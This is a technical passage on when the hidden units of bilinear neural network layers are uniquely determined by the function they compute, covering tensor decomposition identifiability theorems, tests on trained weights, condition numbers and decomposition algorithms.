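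Massarenti and Mella also explain this failure more generally. If each term is itself a generic sum of two or more simpler terms, then a sum of at least two such terms never has a unique decomposition, because we can regroup the simpler terms. In a layer with one output, the simpler terms are the squares that make up each product. We cannot regroup squares this way when they come from units with different output vectors.

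The theorem of this type in *On the dimension of contact loci and the identifiability of tensors* (Ballico, Bernardi and Chiantini, 2017) is unsuitable here because it excludes sets of terms covered by straight lines. The units of a bilinear layer form such a set, because we can hold the product fixed and move p along a line. The paper has a separate argument for the rank-one terms of T, but not for products with an output vector. Massarenti and Mella's theorem allows sets covered by lines, and it does not require the set of units to be smooth.

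That leaves the question of defectivity. Blomenhofer and Casarotti (2023), in *Nondefectivity of invariant secant varieties*, give a bound that needs little more than symmetry. Let N = m + 2n − 2 be the number of free numbers in a unit and D = mn(n + 1)/2 the number of entries of S. Their theorem, applied to our case, says that the shape is not defective for

R ≤ D/N − N.

The proof adds generic units one at a time. As long as the next unit's tangent space intersects the span of the previous units' tangent spaces only at zero, that unit adds all its N dimensions to the span.

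Suppose that the overlap is no longer zero but stays the same when we add another unit. Then replacing one unit with another generic one does not change it, and neither does replacing all the units one by one. So some nonzero tensor lies in the span for every generic choice of units. All tensors with this property form a subspace. An invertible linear change of the inputs or the outputs turns generic units into generic units, so it maps this subspace to itself. But in the space of all possible S, every such change preserves only zero and the whole space. Since the subspace is nonzero, it is the whole space, so the tangent spaces already span everything.

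Once the overlap is positive, it therefore grows with each added unit until the tangent spaces fill the whole space. The overlap cannot exceed N, so filling the space takes at most N units from that point. Filling a space of dimension D requires at least D/N units in total, so subtracting N gives the bound.

Blomenhofer and Casarotti apply their theorem to the rank-one terms of T, to squares with an output vector, and to products of three or more linear forms with a single output. They do not list the units of a bilinear layer, which are products of two linear forms with an output vector. These units also satisfy the theorem's hypotheses, because changing coordinates in the inputs or outputs turns a unit into another unit, and the set of all units is not a union of two smaller sets defined by polynomial equations.

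Combining this bound with the theorem of Massarenti and Mella shows that generic complex hidden units are identified, from S alone, if m ≥ 2, n ≥ 2 and

R + 1 ≤ D/N − N.

This result also holds for real layers, as it did for symmetric blocks. For n = m = 512, the largest width it covers is 42,298, which is 96% of the limit from counting and about 20 times the width of the TinyStories layers. So for almost all weights of the TinyStories shape, no other layer with 2,048 units computes the same function, up to trivial changes. Layers with two or more squaring units are not unique, but they are consistent with this result because they have measure zero among all bilinear layers.

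The improvement comes mainly from the new defectivity bound. For squaring layers with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the corollary that Massarenti and Mella derived from an older bound covers fewer than 128 units, which is fewer than Kruskal's condition covers. With the newer bound, the same argument covers 64,704 units, though it shows uniqueness only among squaring layers.

### Shapes that the theorems leave open

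Subtracting N matters for small layers and for layers with few outputs. When m = n and the expansion factor is 4, the combined result applies from n = 41. For n from 23 to 40, the count allows uniqueness, but none of these theorems establishes it. A Jacobian calculation can settle such a case. For n = 23 and R = 92, we would need to check that the tangent spaces at 93 random units together span 93 × 67 = 6,231 dimensions of the 6,348-dimensional space. If they do, Massarenti and Mella's theorem shows that 92 generic units are identified.

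The smaller MNIST classifier, with 300 inputs, ten outputs and 300 units, is also in the gap. The count allows up to 742 units, but the combined result covers only 133, fewer than the 154 covered by the Kruskal-type condition for S. Almost all weights of this shape give a T with a unique decomposition, but none of the theorems for S covers 300 units. If the Jacobian had full rank for 301 random units, that would prove that generic weights of this shape have identified units.

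Even where a generic theorem applies, particular weights can be exceptions. Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven illustrate this with a deliberately naive test for T that only compares the number of terms with the limit from counting. Outside the exceptional shapes, the test would almost surely give the right answer for randomly drawn weights, but it would also pass weights where two units have the same output vector, even though their decomposition is not unique.

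### The bounds and the trained widths

The table gives the largest width that each result covers for generic weights. Uniqueness is impossible for generic weights above a limit given by a counting argument. The rows marked W = V compare squaring layers only with other squaring layers, and the row for the trisecant lemma includes the requirement R ≤ m.

| Result | Applies to | n = 300, m = 10 | n = 512, m = 10 | n = m = 512 | n = m = 768 | n = m = 1,024 |
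|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widths of trained layers | – | 300 | not stated | 2,048 | 2,048; 3,072 (inferred) | 3,072; 4,096 (inferred) |
| Simultaneous diagonalisation | T | 300 | 512 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
| Kruskal's condition | T | 304 | 516 | 767 | 1,151 | 1,535 |
| Domanov and De Lathauwer, own bound | T | 307 | 519 | 1,000 | 1,507 | 2,015 |
| Chiantini and Ottaviani | T | 512 | 1,024 | 65,536 | 65,536 | 262,144 |
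| Earlier result listed by Domanov and De Lathauwer | T | 1,180 | 2,028 | 86,983 | 196,010 | 348,729 |
| Limit from counting | T | 1,480 | 2,540 | 87,495 | 196,778 | 349,753 |
| Usevich and colleagues | W = V | 304 | 516 | 767 | 1,151 | 1,535 |
| Domanov and De Lathauwer | W = V | 307 | 519 | 991 | 1,496 | 2,002 |
| Blomenhofer and Casarotti with Massarenti and Mella | W = V | 1,151 | 1,998 | 64,704 | 146,208 | 260,480 |
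| Limit from counting | W = V | 1,461 | 2,520 | 65,728 | 147,744 | 262,528 |
| Simultaneous diagonalisation | S | 150 | 256 | 256 | 384 | 512 |
| Kruskal-type condition | S | 154 | 260 | 510 | 766 | 1,022 |
| Trisecant lemma | S | 10 | 10 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
| Blomenhofer and Casarotti with Massarenti and Mella | S | 133 | 239 | 42,298 | 96,214 | 171,976 |
| Limit from counting | S | 742 | 1,272 | 43,833 | 98,517 | 175,047 |

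## Checking the weights of a particular trained layer

A theorem that holds for almost all weights doesn't settle whether a particular trained layer is an exception. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, and weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero) can push a unit's weights into one of the exceptional cases. Many exceptions are easy to recognise from W, V and P. Proving that a given layer is not an exception is much harder, and none of the proofs described below works at the widths of the language models.

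### Exact failures

If any of a unit's three vectors is zero, the unit contributes nothing to the output, and its other two vectors can be anything. One such dead unit also makes every other unit non-unique, because we can split any live unit's output vector into two parts and give one part to the dead unit, together with a copy of the input vectors. We can also use the dead unit to rewrite a live unit's product as a difference of two squares. Strictly speaking, then, no unit is identified at width R, and we have to delete the dead unit and check uniqueness again at width R − 1.

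The decomposition is also not unique whenever fewer than R units could compute the function. Usevich and colleagues prove this in their Lemma 30 for networks whose units raise a single projection to a power. They take a smaller network and add a unit with a zero input vector. The new unit's output vector can be anything without changing the function, so infinitely many wider networks compute it. The same argument works for bilinear layers.

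Their Lemma 31 says that the hidden activations of a unique network are linearly independent polynomials. The bilinear case needs its own short argument. Suppose that

Σ_r c_r (w_r·x)(v_r·x) = 0 for all x,

where the coefficients c_r are not all zero. Adding u cᵀ to P, for any vector u, then leaves the function unchanged, so the function does not determine the output vectors. If c_s is not zero, the choice u = −p_s/c_s makes the output vector of unit s zero, so the layer has a unit too many.

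Deleting that unit doesn't always solve the problem. If only two of the c_r are nonzero, the two products are proportional and we can merge them into one unit. If three or more are nonzero, we have to choose which unit to delete, and different choices usually leave different units. For example, (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂) is the difference of (x₁ − x₃)(x₁ + x₃) and (x₂ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), so if a layer has all three products, we can delete any one of them and use the other two to replace it.

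A layer can have more units than it needs even when its products are linearly independent. The units p x₁² and −p x₂² have independent products, but the single unit p(x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂) computes their sum. This is possible because the two output vectors, p and −p, are proportional. Any two units with proportional output vectors can be rewritten in the same ways as a two-unit layer with one output, no matter how many outputs the full layer has.

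Two units can also share an input vector w. Then for every t

p₁(w·x)(v₁·x) + p₂(w·x)(v₂·x) = (p₁ + t p₂)(w·x)(v₁·x) + p₂(w·x)((v₂ − t v₁)·x).

On the right, the first unit's output increases by t p₂(w·x)(v₁·x) and the second's decreases by the same amount. Together, the two units multiply the number w·x by the output of the linear map p₁v₁ᵀ + p₂v₂ᵀ. The function determines this map but not how it splits into two terms, just as the function of a purely linear layer doesn't determine its hidden units. If k units share an input vector, they have k(k − 1) free parameters besides rescaling.

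This pattern might well be useful in a network. In the TinyStories circuit that Pearce and colleagues describe, negation reverses both positive and negative sentiment. If two hidden units multiplied the same negation vector by two different sentiment vectors, the layer's function would determine the negation vector but not the two sentiment vectors.

The shared vector may be a row of W in one unit and a row of V in the other, since exchanging w_r with v_r is a trivial change. The tensor T can then still have a unique CP decomposition. Checking W and V separately would miss the failure, because both matrices can still have the largest Kruskal ranks their shapes allow.

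A single squaring unit, meaning one whose w_r and v_r are proportional, does not by itself make the decomposition non-unique. Two of them always allow a continuum of other decompositions, as we saw when comparing T with S.

Some failures leave only finitely many alternatives. We saw one in layers with three inputs, where any two of three products can serve as the units. The same happens inside a layer of any size if the four input vectors of two units span only three dimensions and any three of the four are independent. With the products E₁ = (x₁ − x₃)(x₁ + x₃), E₂ = (x₂ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) and E₃ = (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂), for instance,

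p₁E₁ + p₂E₂ = p₁E₃ + (p₁ + p₂)E₂.

If the four input vectors are independent instead, as in the example with x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, we can exchange the pair for another pair only if the output vectors are proportional. Larger groups of units may still have alternatives. For example, a layer with four hidden units, four inputs and four outputs can have up to 210 possible sets of hidden units over the complex numbers.

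### Zero and nearly parallel vectors

Apart from zeros, exact coincidences are unlikely in floating-point weights. Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven (2014), in *An algorithm for generic and low-rank specific identifiability of complex tensors*, point out that exceptional tensors are unstable. If almost all tensors of a given rank have a unique decomposition, a general change, however small, turns an exceptional tensor of that rank into one with a unique decomposition. A search for failures therefore needs a tolerance, and how much a near-failure matters depends on the conditioning of the problem.

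The cheapest check looks for dead units. The length of a single vector means little because we can move length between a unit's three vectors by rescaling. The size of the unit's contribution to S does not depend on the scaling. It is

‖p_r‖ · √(½[‖w_r‖²‖v_r‖² + (w_r·v_r)²]).

The next step is to compute the cosines between pairs of vectors. A TinyStories layer with 2,048 hidden units has about 2.1 million pairs of output vectors and, with 4,096 input vectors from W and V, about 8.4 million pairs of input vectors. Computing all the inner products of the input vectors takes fewer than 9 billion multiplications, which a graphics processor can do in well under a second. For random directions in 512 dimensions, the largest cosine among so many pairs is about 0.24, so a cosine of 0.9 would stand out. The cosine between a unit's w_r and v_r shows whether the unit squares a projection.

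We can also use the same inner products to check whether the four input vectors of two units are linearly dependent. For each pair of units, we scale the vectors to length one and compute the determinant of their 4 × 4 matrix of inner products, which is zero exactly when the vectors are dependent. This is still quick for 2.1 million pairs.

### Linear dependence among the products

To find dependences among more than two products, we can compute the R × R matrix Γ with entries

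Γ_rs = ½[(w_r·w_s)(v_r·v_s) + (w_r·v_s)(v_r·w_s)].

This is the inner product of E_r and E_s, the symmetric matrices of the two units' products. For any coefficients c,

cᵀΓc = ‖Σ_r c_r E_r‖².

An eigenvector c of Γ with eigenvalue zero therefore gives coefficients for which the weighted sum of the products is zero. We can then add u cᵀ to P, for any vector u, without changing the function. If all eigenvalues are positive, the products are linearly independent, and no other P gives the same function with these W and V.

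We can compute Γ from the inner products we already have, using only entrywise multiplications and additions. For 2,048 units, Γ has 4.2 million entries, and finding its eigenvalues takes seconds. Dividing row r and column r by √Γ_rr before finding the eigenvalues helps, because otherwise a unit with short input vectors produces a small eigenvalue even if its product is far from any combination of the others.

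Positive eigenvalues of Γ do not show that the function determines W and V. For the units x₁² and x₂² with separate outputs, Γ is the identity matrix, the best possible result, but a continuum of other pairs of units gives the same function. Γ also does not depend on the output vectors, so it cannot be used to check whether two of them are proportional.

### The Jacobian at the trained weights

The rank of the Jacobian J of S at random weights shows whether a shape is defective. We can also compute the rank at the trained weights to check whether this particular layer belongs to a continuous family of layers with different hidden units but the same function. For each unit, changing (p_r, w_r, v_r) in the direction (p_r, −w_r, 0) or (0, w_r, −v_r) only rescales its vectors and leaves S fixed to first order. The null space of J therefore has at least 2R dimensions. If it has exactly 2R, rescaling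 is the only way to change the trained weights continuously while keeping the same function.

A TinyStories layer has 3,145,728 weights, and the null space should have 4,096 dimensions. Writing out JᵀJ, which has the same null space as J, would take 9.9 trillion entries, or about 40 terabytes in single precision. But we can multiply JᵀJ by a vector without writing it out. Given two layers with weights P, W, V and P̃, W̃, Ṽ, the inner product of their symmetrised tensors is

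⟨S, S̃⟩ = ½ Σ_r Σ_s (p_r·p̃_s)[(w_r·w̃_s)(v_r·ṽ_s) + (w_r·ṽ_s)(v_r·w̃_s)].

We can compute half the squared distance, ½‖S̃ − S‖², from such inner products. If we hold the trained layer fixed and vary the other, the matrix of second derivatives of this quantity is exactly JᵀJ where the two layers coincide, because the remaining terms contain the factor S̃ − S, which is zero there.

Automatic differentiation can multiply this matrix by any change δ in the weights. Written out by hand, the calculation needs about fifteen matrix products with 2.1 billion multiplications each, and it stores no matrix larger than 2,048 × 2,048. The number δᵀJᵀJδ is the squared length of the first-order change in S.

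To look for further null directions, we remove the rescaling directions from δ, which is easy because the two directions for one unit involve no other unit's weights. We then search for the smallest eigenvalue on the remaining space with an iterative method such as the Lanczos algorithm, which needs only matrix-vector products. A thousand products take about 3 × 10¹³ multiplications, a modest amount for a graphics processor.

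This search is better at finding failures than at ruling them out, because the algorithm's estimate is never below the true smallest eigenvalue, apart from rounding errors. A run that stops early may overestimate that eigenvalue and miss a null direction. The eigenvalues of JᵀJ are the squares of J's singular values, so rounding in double precision makes singular values below roughly 10⁻⁸ of the largest one indistinguishable from zero.

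An exact rank calculation would avoid both problems, but it is too large to run routinely on a language model's layer. It is realistic for the smaller MNIST classifier, which has 300 inputs, ten outputs and 300 units. The classifier has 183,000 weights, so the matrix JᵀJ has 33 billion entries, which fit in the memory of a large server.

If the trained classifier's Jacobian had a null space of exactly 600 dimensions, almost all layers of the same shape would have finitely identifiable units. For the classifier itself, this would rule out only a continuous family of alternative decompositions through its weights. Usevich and colleagues note that finite identifiability is a much stronger property than identifiability near one set of weights.

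Conversely, a larger null space doesn't always mean that the units can vary without changing S. If w_r = v_r, adding any vector d to w_r and subtracting it from v_r leaves their product unchanged to first order. A layer with one squaring unit therefore has n − 1 extra null directions, even if its units are identified. To confirm a suspected family of decompositions, we have to move a finite distance along it and check that S can stay the same.

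The table shows how each failure affects the three tests when nothing else is wrong with the layer.

| Failure | Sizes and angles | Smallest eigenvalue of Γ | Null directions beyond 2R |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_r is zero | size is zero | unaffected | 2n − 2 |
| w_r is zero | size is zero | zero | m + n − 2 |
| Two units have the same pair of input vectors | two cosines of ±1 | zero | m |
| Three or more products are dependent | often no sign | zero | at least m |
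| Two output vectors are proportional | cosine of ±1 | unaffected | 4 |
| Two units share one input vector | cosine of ±1 | unaffected | 2 |
| Two units square a projection | cosine of ±1 within each unit | unaffected | 2(n − 1) |
| Four input vectors of two units span three dimensions, any three independent | 4 × 4 determinant is zero | unaffected | 0 |

### Certificates for a given tensor

A layer can pass all these tests and still have other rank decompositions far from its own weights. To rule them out, we need a certificate, a condition on the given vectors that guarantees uniqueness.

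Checking the certificates from simultaneous diagonalisation takes only one or two rank computations and a pairwise comparison of the output vectors. But the certificates can succeed only up to n/2 units for S and n units for T.

In *Effective criteria for specific identifiability of tensors and forms*, Chiantini and colleagues recommend the faster certificate for T over a full check of Kruskal's condition. Their example is a 100 × 90 × 10 tensor with 90 terms. On a computer that does 10 billion operations per second, checking that every set of ten of the 90 vectors in the shortest direction is independent would take about six days, while the pairwise comparison would take 4 microseconds.

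When R is larger than n, computing Kruskal ranks becomes impractical, because the direct method checks every subset of the required size. With 512 inputs and outputs, Kruskal's condition allows at most 767 units, and at that limit all three Kruskal ranks must be 512. Each of the three matrices then has more than 10²¹⁰ subsets of 512 vectors to check. Testing random subsets can reveal a linear dependence but cannot prove that there is none.

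There is probably no efficient way around this, since verifying Kruskal's condition is NP-hard, as Bhargava, Schulman and Sivan note in *An Algorithmic Proof of Kruskal's Tensor Decomposition Theorem*. The cosines give an easily computed bound, because k vectors are independent if no cosine between two of them exceeds 1/k in absolute value. But with cosines as large as 0.24, this guarantees independence only for groups of up to four vectors.

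Decomposing T with an algorithm and finding the trained units again would not prove them unique. Bhargava and colleagues give an algorithm for every tensor that satisfies Kruskal's condition, but they point out that nobody can efficiently certify the result as a decomposition of minimal length without already knowing that the tensor satisfies the condition. The algorithm's running time is exponential in the smallest Kruskal rank, or in a smaller number if the condition holds by a margin. For classifiers with ten outputs, this exponent stays bounded however many inputs they have.

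Chiantini and colleagues call a criterion *effective* if it succeeds for almost all tensors in the range where it applies. They prove that Kruskal's criterion remains effective for tensors with four or more indices if one first groups the indices into three sets. T has only three indices, so Kruskal's criterion can be used without grouping.

They also explain a limitation of Kruskal's approach. Multiplying each term by its own nonzero number does not change the Kruskal ranks, so a layer can satisfy Kruskal's condition only if every layer we get by rescaling its output vectors also has a unique T. They know of no criterion that takes the sizes of the terms into account, but suggest that one might work at higher ranks.

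The generalisation by Lovitz and Petrov uses the dimensions that each group of units spans. They describe the cost as essentially the same as for Kruskal's condition, because both require these dimensions for the subsets. The inequality for the whole set of R units is much cheaper to check, since it needs only the ordinary ranks of P, W and V:

rank P + rank W + rank V ≥ 2R + 2.

By itself, it guarantees a weak form of uniqueness. In any other decomposition of T into R terms, some but not all of the terms have the same sum as some group of the original terms.

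One of Lovitz and Petrov's examples shows why a certificate of uniqueness for T may not establish that the layer's function determines its hidden units. The example decomposes a 4 × 4 × 4 tensor into five terms, with all three Kruskal ranks equal to 2. As a layer, its first four units square x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ and write the results to separate outputs. The fifth multiplies x₂ + x₄ by x₁ + x₄ and writes to outputs 2 and 3. Lovitz and Petrov's theorem proves that T has a unique CP decomposition, which Kruskal's theorem cannot do here. But the layer's function does not determine its hidden units, because the layer has four squaring units and two are enough to allow a different set of units to compute the same function.

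Other criteria for T, by Domanov, De Lathauwer and Sørensen, go somewhat beyond Kruskal's limit. Lovitz and Petrov note that these criteria still require Kruskal ranks above a certain threshold, which a layer with 512 inputs and outputs can't meet if its width exceeds 1,022. Even the conditions that Lovitz and Petrov call easy to check compared with others are hard to check for tensors of this size. One of them requires computing the rank of a matrix built from determinants, and for a layer with 1,000 units this matrix would have about 10²⁹⁹ columns.

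The 2014 paper by Chiantini and colleagues gives a different kind of certificate. Their method first computes the span of the tangent spaces at the given rank-one terms. It then uses the rank of a matrix of second derivatives at each term to check whether a curve of other rank-one tensors, with tangent spaces inside the same span, passes through the given terms. If no such curve exists, the decomposition is unique, provided that T is a nonsingular point of the set of all tensors with R terms (including their limits).

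The proviso that the point be nonsingular is hard to check. At a singular point, two sheets of this set may cross, and each sheet can supply its own decomposition. Proving that a point is nonsingular requires equations for the set near that point, and Chiantini and colleagues have them only for small ranks. They certify uniqueness for a 5 × 5 × 5 tensor with seven terms, one more than Kruskal's condition allows. Their method applies to rank-one terms, and a hidden unit contributes a rank-one term to S only if it squares a projection.

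For layers with between n/2 and n units, the Kruskal-type condition for whole units can certify S, but it also requires checking many subsets. With 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the condition applies to at most 510 units. At that limit, the input vectors of every group of 256 units must be independent, and there are about 10¹⁵² such groups. The table lists the certificates for layers with 512 inputs and 512 outputs.

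| Condition on the weights | Applies to | Largest possible width | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent w_r, independent v_r, no two p_r proportional | T | 512 | two ranks and a pairwise comparison |
| Kruskal's condition | T | 767 | ranks of subsets of vectors |
| Dimensions spanned by every group of units | T | 767 | ranks for all groups |
| Criteria of Domanov, De Lathauwer and Sørensen | T | 1,022 | ranks of very large matrices |
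| All 2R input vectors independent, no two p_r proportional | S | 256 | one rank and a pairwise comparison |
| Kruskal-type condition for whole units | S | 510 | ranks for groups of units |

The TinyStories layers of this shape have 2,048 units, twice as many as the most permissive condition for T allows and four times as many as the most permissive one for S. The conditions in the table therefore cannot prove that these layers' hidden units are identified, but we can still search for failures and rule out particular kinds.

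### Spectra, weight decay and input noise

For trained weights, Pearce and colleagues report eigenvalues for single output directions. In their MNIST classifier, each digit's matrix has 512 eigenvalues, and only a small fraction are large enough to matter. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowers the accuracy by about 0.01%.

A low-rank matrix for one output direction doesn't show that hidden units are free to vary or unnecessary. A unit drops out of the matrix whenever its output vector is perpendicular to that direction. If a layer computes x₁x₂ as its first output and x₃x₄ as its second, each output's matrix has rank 2 although there are four inputs. Only one unit contributes to each output, and both units are identified. The rank may also be low because several units' contributions partly cancel along the chosen direction, but their effects on other outputs can still distinguish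 them.

Low ranks for all outputs together can be evidence of unnecessary units. An output a whose matrix has p_a positive and q_a negative eigenvalues needs only max(p_a, q_a) units, as we saw for a single output. Giving each output its own units, we need at most

Σ_a max(p_a, q_a)

units in total. If this number is below R, the layer has too many units, and they are not identified.

The bound matters for classifiers because they have few outputs. The MNIST classifier has 300 hidden units, but keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit gives a simplified function that is nearly as accurate and needs at most 100 units. The trained function may still need all 300, because the discarded eigenvalues were small but not zero, and small changes in the outputs have little effect on classification accuracy.

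For a language model with 512 outputs and 2,048 units, the bound is useful only if the outputs need fewer than four units each on average. If the two-eigenvector approximations of Pearce and colleagues were exact for 512 independent output directions, 1,024 units would be enough. But a correlation of 0.75, which most of their features exceeded, leaves about 44% of the variance unexplained, so these results don't show that the language models have unnecessary units.

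The toy model with the hidden target image is a clearer case, because only the difference between its two outputs affects the decision. If we keep only this difference, the layer has a single output, so its hidden units are not identified if there is more than one. The matrix for the difference has one large positive eigenvalue and others close to zero, so a few hidden units could closely approximate it.

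The top eigenvectors of the MNIST models were similar across five training runs, with cosines between 0.8 and 0.9 depending on the size of the model. This is little evidence about whether the hidden units were also similar, because the eigenvectors depend only on the function the model computes. Two runs that learned the same function would have the same eigenvectors (up to sign, if the eigenvalues are distinct) even if their hidden units were completely different.

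Weight decay affects the spectrum. Pearce and colleagues measured the number of important eigenvalues by

(Σ_i |λ_i|)² / Σ_i λ_i²,

which equals k if k eigenvalues have the same size and the rest are zero. More weight decay lowered this number and left the eigenvectors largely unchanged. They used a weight decay of 1.0 for the MNIST models and 0.1 for the language models.

Weight decay also gives a reason to expect dead units. Suppose training adds a penalty of ½λ(‖p_r‖² + ‖w_r‖² + ‖v_r‖²) for each unit, and let s be the product of the three lengths. For a fixed s, the penalty is smallest when the three vectors have equal length, and it is then (3/2)λs^(2/3). If two units with the same directions each contribute half of s, their combined penalty is 2^(1/3) times that of a single unit contributing all of s, or about 26% more. Merging duplicate units and leaving one of them at zero therefore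 reduces the penalty.

Once two of a unit's three vectors are zero, gradient descent cannot make the unit contribute to the output again, because the gradient for each vector contains the other two as factors. This is only a rough guide to the models of Pearce and colleagues, because they trained with AdamW, an optimiser that shrinks the weights in a separate step instead of adding a penalty to the loss.

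Weight decay can also make hidden units look uniquely determined by the layer's function when they are not. Among layers with the same function, it favours those with small weights, so repeated training runs might arrive at similar units even though other units would give the same function.

Pearce and colleagues say in their main text that adding more random noise to the training images gives a spectrum of lower rank, but the measurements in their appendix show that the number of important eigenvalues increases. They consistently find that noise makes the eigenvectors look more like digits. Without noise, the eigenvectors pick up isolated pixels near the edge of the image, and the researchers could mislead the classifier using pixels that were active in fewer than 1% of the images.

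Noise also affects whether the training data determine S at all. Dense noise varies the images in every direction of the image space, so two layers that agree on all noisy images compute the same function of the image.

None of these measurements shows how many hidden units have vectors close to zero or nearly parallel to another unit's, and Pearce and colleagues do not report that number for their bilinear layers. The dead features they mention belong to their sparse autoencoders. They said they would publish their language models. Comparing all pairs of vectors and computing the eigenvalues of Γ would take only seconds per layer.

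## Recovering the units when the functions agree only approximately

Two training runs never end with exactly the same function, so a theorem about layers that compute the same function does not apply directly to any pair of trained layers. We need to know how far the hidden units can differ when the symmetrised tensors are close, which depends on the weights. A 1% change in S changes the units by about 1% in some layers, but can allow very different units in others.

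### The condition number of a decomposition

Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2016), in *The condition number of join decompositions*, measure this sensitivity with a single number. Their definition covers CP decompositions and some decompositions into blocks, and it also fits the products in a bilinear layer. Write U_r = p_r ⊗ E_r for the contribution of unit r to S, and ‖·‖ for the square root of the sum of squared entries. If the contributions change by ΔU_r, then S changes by ΔS, the sum of these changes. The condition number κ is the largest possible value of

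√(Σ_r ‖ΔU_r‖²) / ‖ΔS‖

in the limit of small changes. With κ = 10, a small change in S can come with a change in the units that is ten times as large.

We can compute κ from the tangent spaces, which contain the first-order changes of each unit. We take an orthonormal basis of each tangent space and use all the basis vectors as the columns of one matrix. κ is 1 divided by the smallest singular value of that matrix. If the tangent spaces are mutually perpendicular, κ is 1, its lowest possible value. If two of them nearly share a direction, a change in one unit can almost cancel a change in another, and κ is large.

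Take two units that compute x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, with output vectors p₁ and p₂ of length one at an angle θ. The first tangent space contains p₁x₁x₃ and the second contains p₂x₁x₃. The same happens for the three other products that take one input from each unit, and all other directions in the two tangent spaces are perpendicular. The smallest singular value is therefore √(1 − cos θ), which gives

κ = 1 / (√2 sin(θ/2)).

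The family of alternatives from the layer with one output attains this value. If we replace the two products by x₁(x₂ + t x₃) and x₃(x₄ − t x₁), the function changes by t(p₁ − p₂)x₁x₃, which is small when p₁ and p₂ are nearly parallel. At t = 1, the second input vector of the first unit has turned by 45°. The table shows the resulting change in S.

| Angle between the output vectors | κ | Change in S at t = 1, relative to its size |
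|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 | 100% |
| 45° | 1.8 | 54% |
| 10° | 8.1 | 12% |
| 1° | 81 | 1.2% |

The function determines both units at every angle in the table. But at 1°, someone who knows the function only to within 2% can't tell the original units from those at t = 1.

For random weights, very large condition numbers are common enough to affect averages. *The average condition number of most tensor rank decomposition problems is infinite* (2019) reports the result in its title for CP decompositions. In the two-unit example, if p₁ and p₂ have random directions in a plane, the chance that the lines along them meet at an angle below θ is proportional to θ, while κ grows like 1/θ, so the average of κ is infinite even though its median is only about 1.8.

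For a trained layer, we can estimate κ by replacing each unit's columns with orthonormal ones and then running the iterative search for null directions of the Jacobian. This search can overestimate the smallest singular value, so it gives only a lower bound on κ.

Since κ measures changes in the products, it can miss changes in the input vectors of a unit that nearly squares a projection. For example,

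x₁² − 0.01x₂² = (x₁ − 0.1x₂)(x₁ + 0.1x₂).

Replacing x₂ by x₃ changes the matrix of this product by 1.4% but turns each of the two input vectors by about 8°. If we change the sign of the small term instead, the form no longer factors over the real numbers.

### Alternatives far from the original units

The condition number describes only small changes, so a very different set of units can compute almost the same function even when κ is low. We saw that p₁(x₁² − x₃²) + p₂(x₂² − x₃²) has three sets of units. If we replace the factor x₂ + x₃ in the second product by x₂ + x₃ + ηx₄, where η is small, the four input vectors become independent, so the function determines both units if p₁ and p₂ are not proportional. But the units (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂) and (x₂ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), with output vectors p₁ and p₁ + p₂, are far from the original ones and still match the function up to an error proportional to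 η.

A robust uniqueness theorem has to exclude these distant alternatives too. *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability* (Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan, 2013) proves one by strengthening Kruskal's condition. The ordinary Kruskal rank counts vectors as independent even if they are nearly dependent. The robust version, for a threshold τ, is the largest k such that every matrix formed from k of the vectors has smallest singular value at least 1/τ. If the robust Kruskal ranks of the p_r, w_r and v_r add up to at least 2R + 2, any other decomposition into R terms that nearly reproduces T must have nearly the same terms, up to order and scale. The permitted error in T is the desired accuracy of the vectors divided by a polynomial in τ, the size of the tensor and the bounds on the vectors' lengths.

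The bounds on the lengths are necessary because very large units can nearly cancel. Consider the outputs

f₁ = x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and f₂ = x₁x₂.

No layer with two units computes f₁ and f₂ exactly, because the only linear combinations of them that are single products are multiples of f₂. But two units can come arbitrarily close. One computes (x₁ + εx₃)(x₂ + εx₄) with output vector (1/ε, 1), and the other computes x₁x₂ with output vector (−1/ε, 0). Their sum differs from (f₁, f₂) only by terms proportional to ε or ε². At ε = 0.01, both output vectors have length about 100, although the function's coefficients are at most 1. Weight decay penalizes such pairs, so it also helps keep the units well determined.

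The robust theorem guarantees very little at the largest widths that Kruskal's condition covers. *The smoothed complexity of Frank-Wolfe methods via conditioning of random matrices and polytopes* (2020) shows that at Kruskal's limit the theorem gives a polynomial error bound for at most an exponentially small fraction of Gaussian matrices. With 512 inputs and outputs and 767 units, the theorem requires every subset of 512 vectors from each set to be far from linearly dependent. A random matrix almost surely has no exactly dependent subset of this size, but it has so many subsets that some are extremely close to dependent. If the condition held robustly only for subsets of 256 vectors, the theorem would cover 383 units, fewer than the layer's 512 inputs.

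The trained language models have 2,048 or more units, so they fail even the ordinary form of Kruskal's condition. The theorem also assumes that the two tensors T are close, but similar functions guarantee only that the symmetrised tensors S are close. For two squaring units, T can change a great deal while S stays fixed.

### Finding units from the tensor alone

We can calculate κ and the robust Kruskal ranks only from a set of units, so if we have just the function, and hence S, we first have to find a decomposition. S alone gives lower bounds on the number of units. For example, each unit adds a matrix of rank at most 2 to a combined slice, so a slice of rank 512 requires at least 256 units.

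For the weight tensor T, an algorithm by Koiran finds generic decompositions with up to 4n/3 units when there are at least four outputs. Kothari, Moitra and Wein (2024), in *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings*, extend the range to nearly 2n for n × n × n tensors. They rearrange the entries of T into a larger matrix whose rank reveals the number of terms. The simplest matrix of this kind uses three slices:

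[[0, T₃, −T₂], [−T₃, 0, T₁], [T₂, −T₁, 0]].

If T has a single term p ⊗ w ⊗ v, this is the matrix that takes cross products with p, combined with wvᵀ. The first factor has rank 2 and the second has rank 1, so each term adds at most 2 to the total rank. The large matrix has 3n rows and can therefore count up to 3n/2 terms. With 2q + 1 slices, the same construction counts up to

n(2q + 1)/(q + 1)

terms, which approaches 2n as q grows. The matrix grows quickly too. Reaching 1.9n takes q = 9, and the matrix then has 92,378n rows, or about 47 million for n = 512. Kothari and colleagues prove that no flattening of this type can exceed 2n for such tensors.

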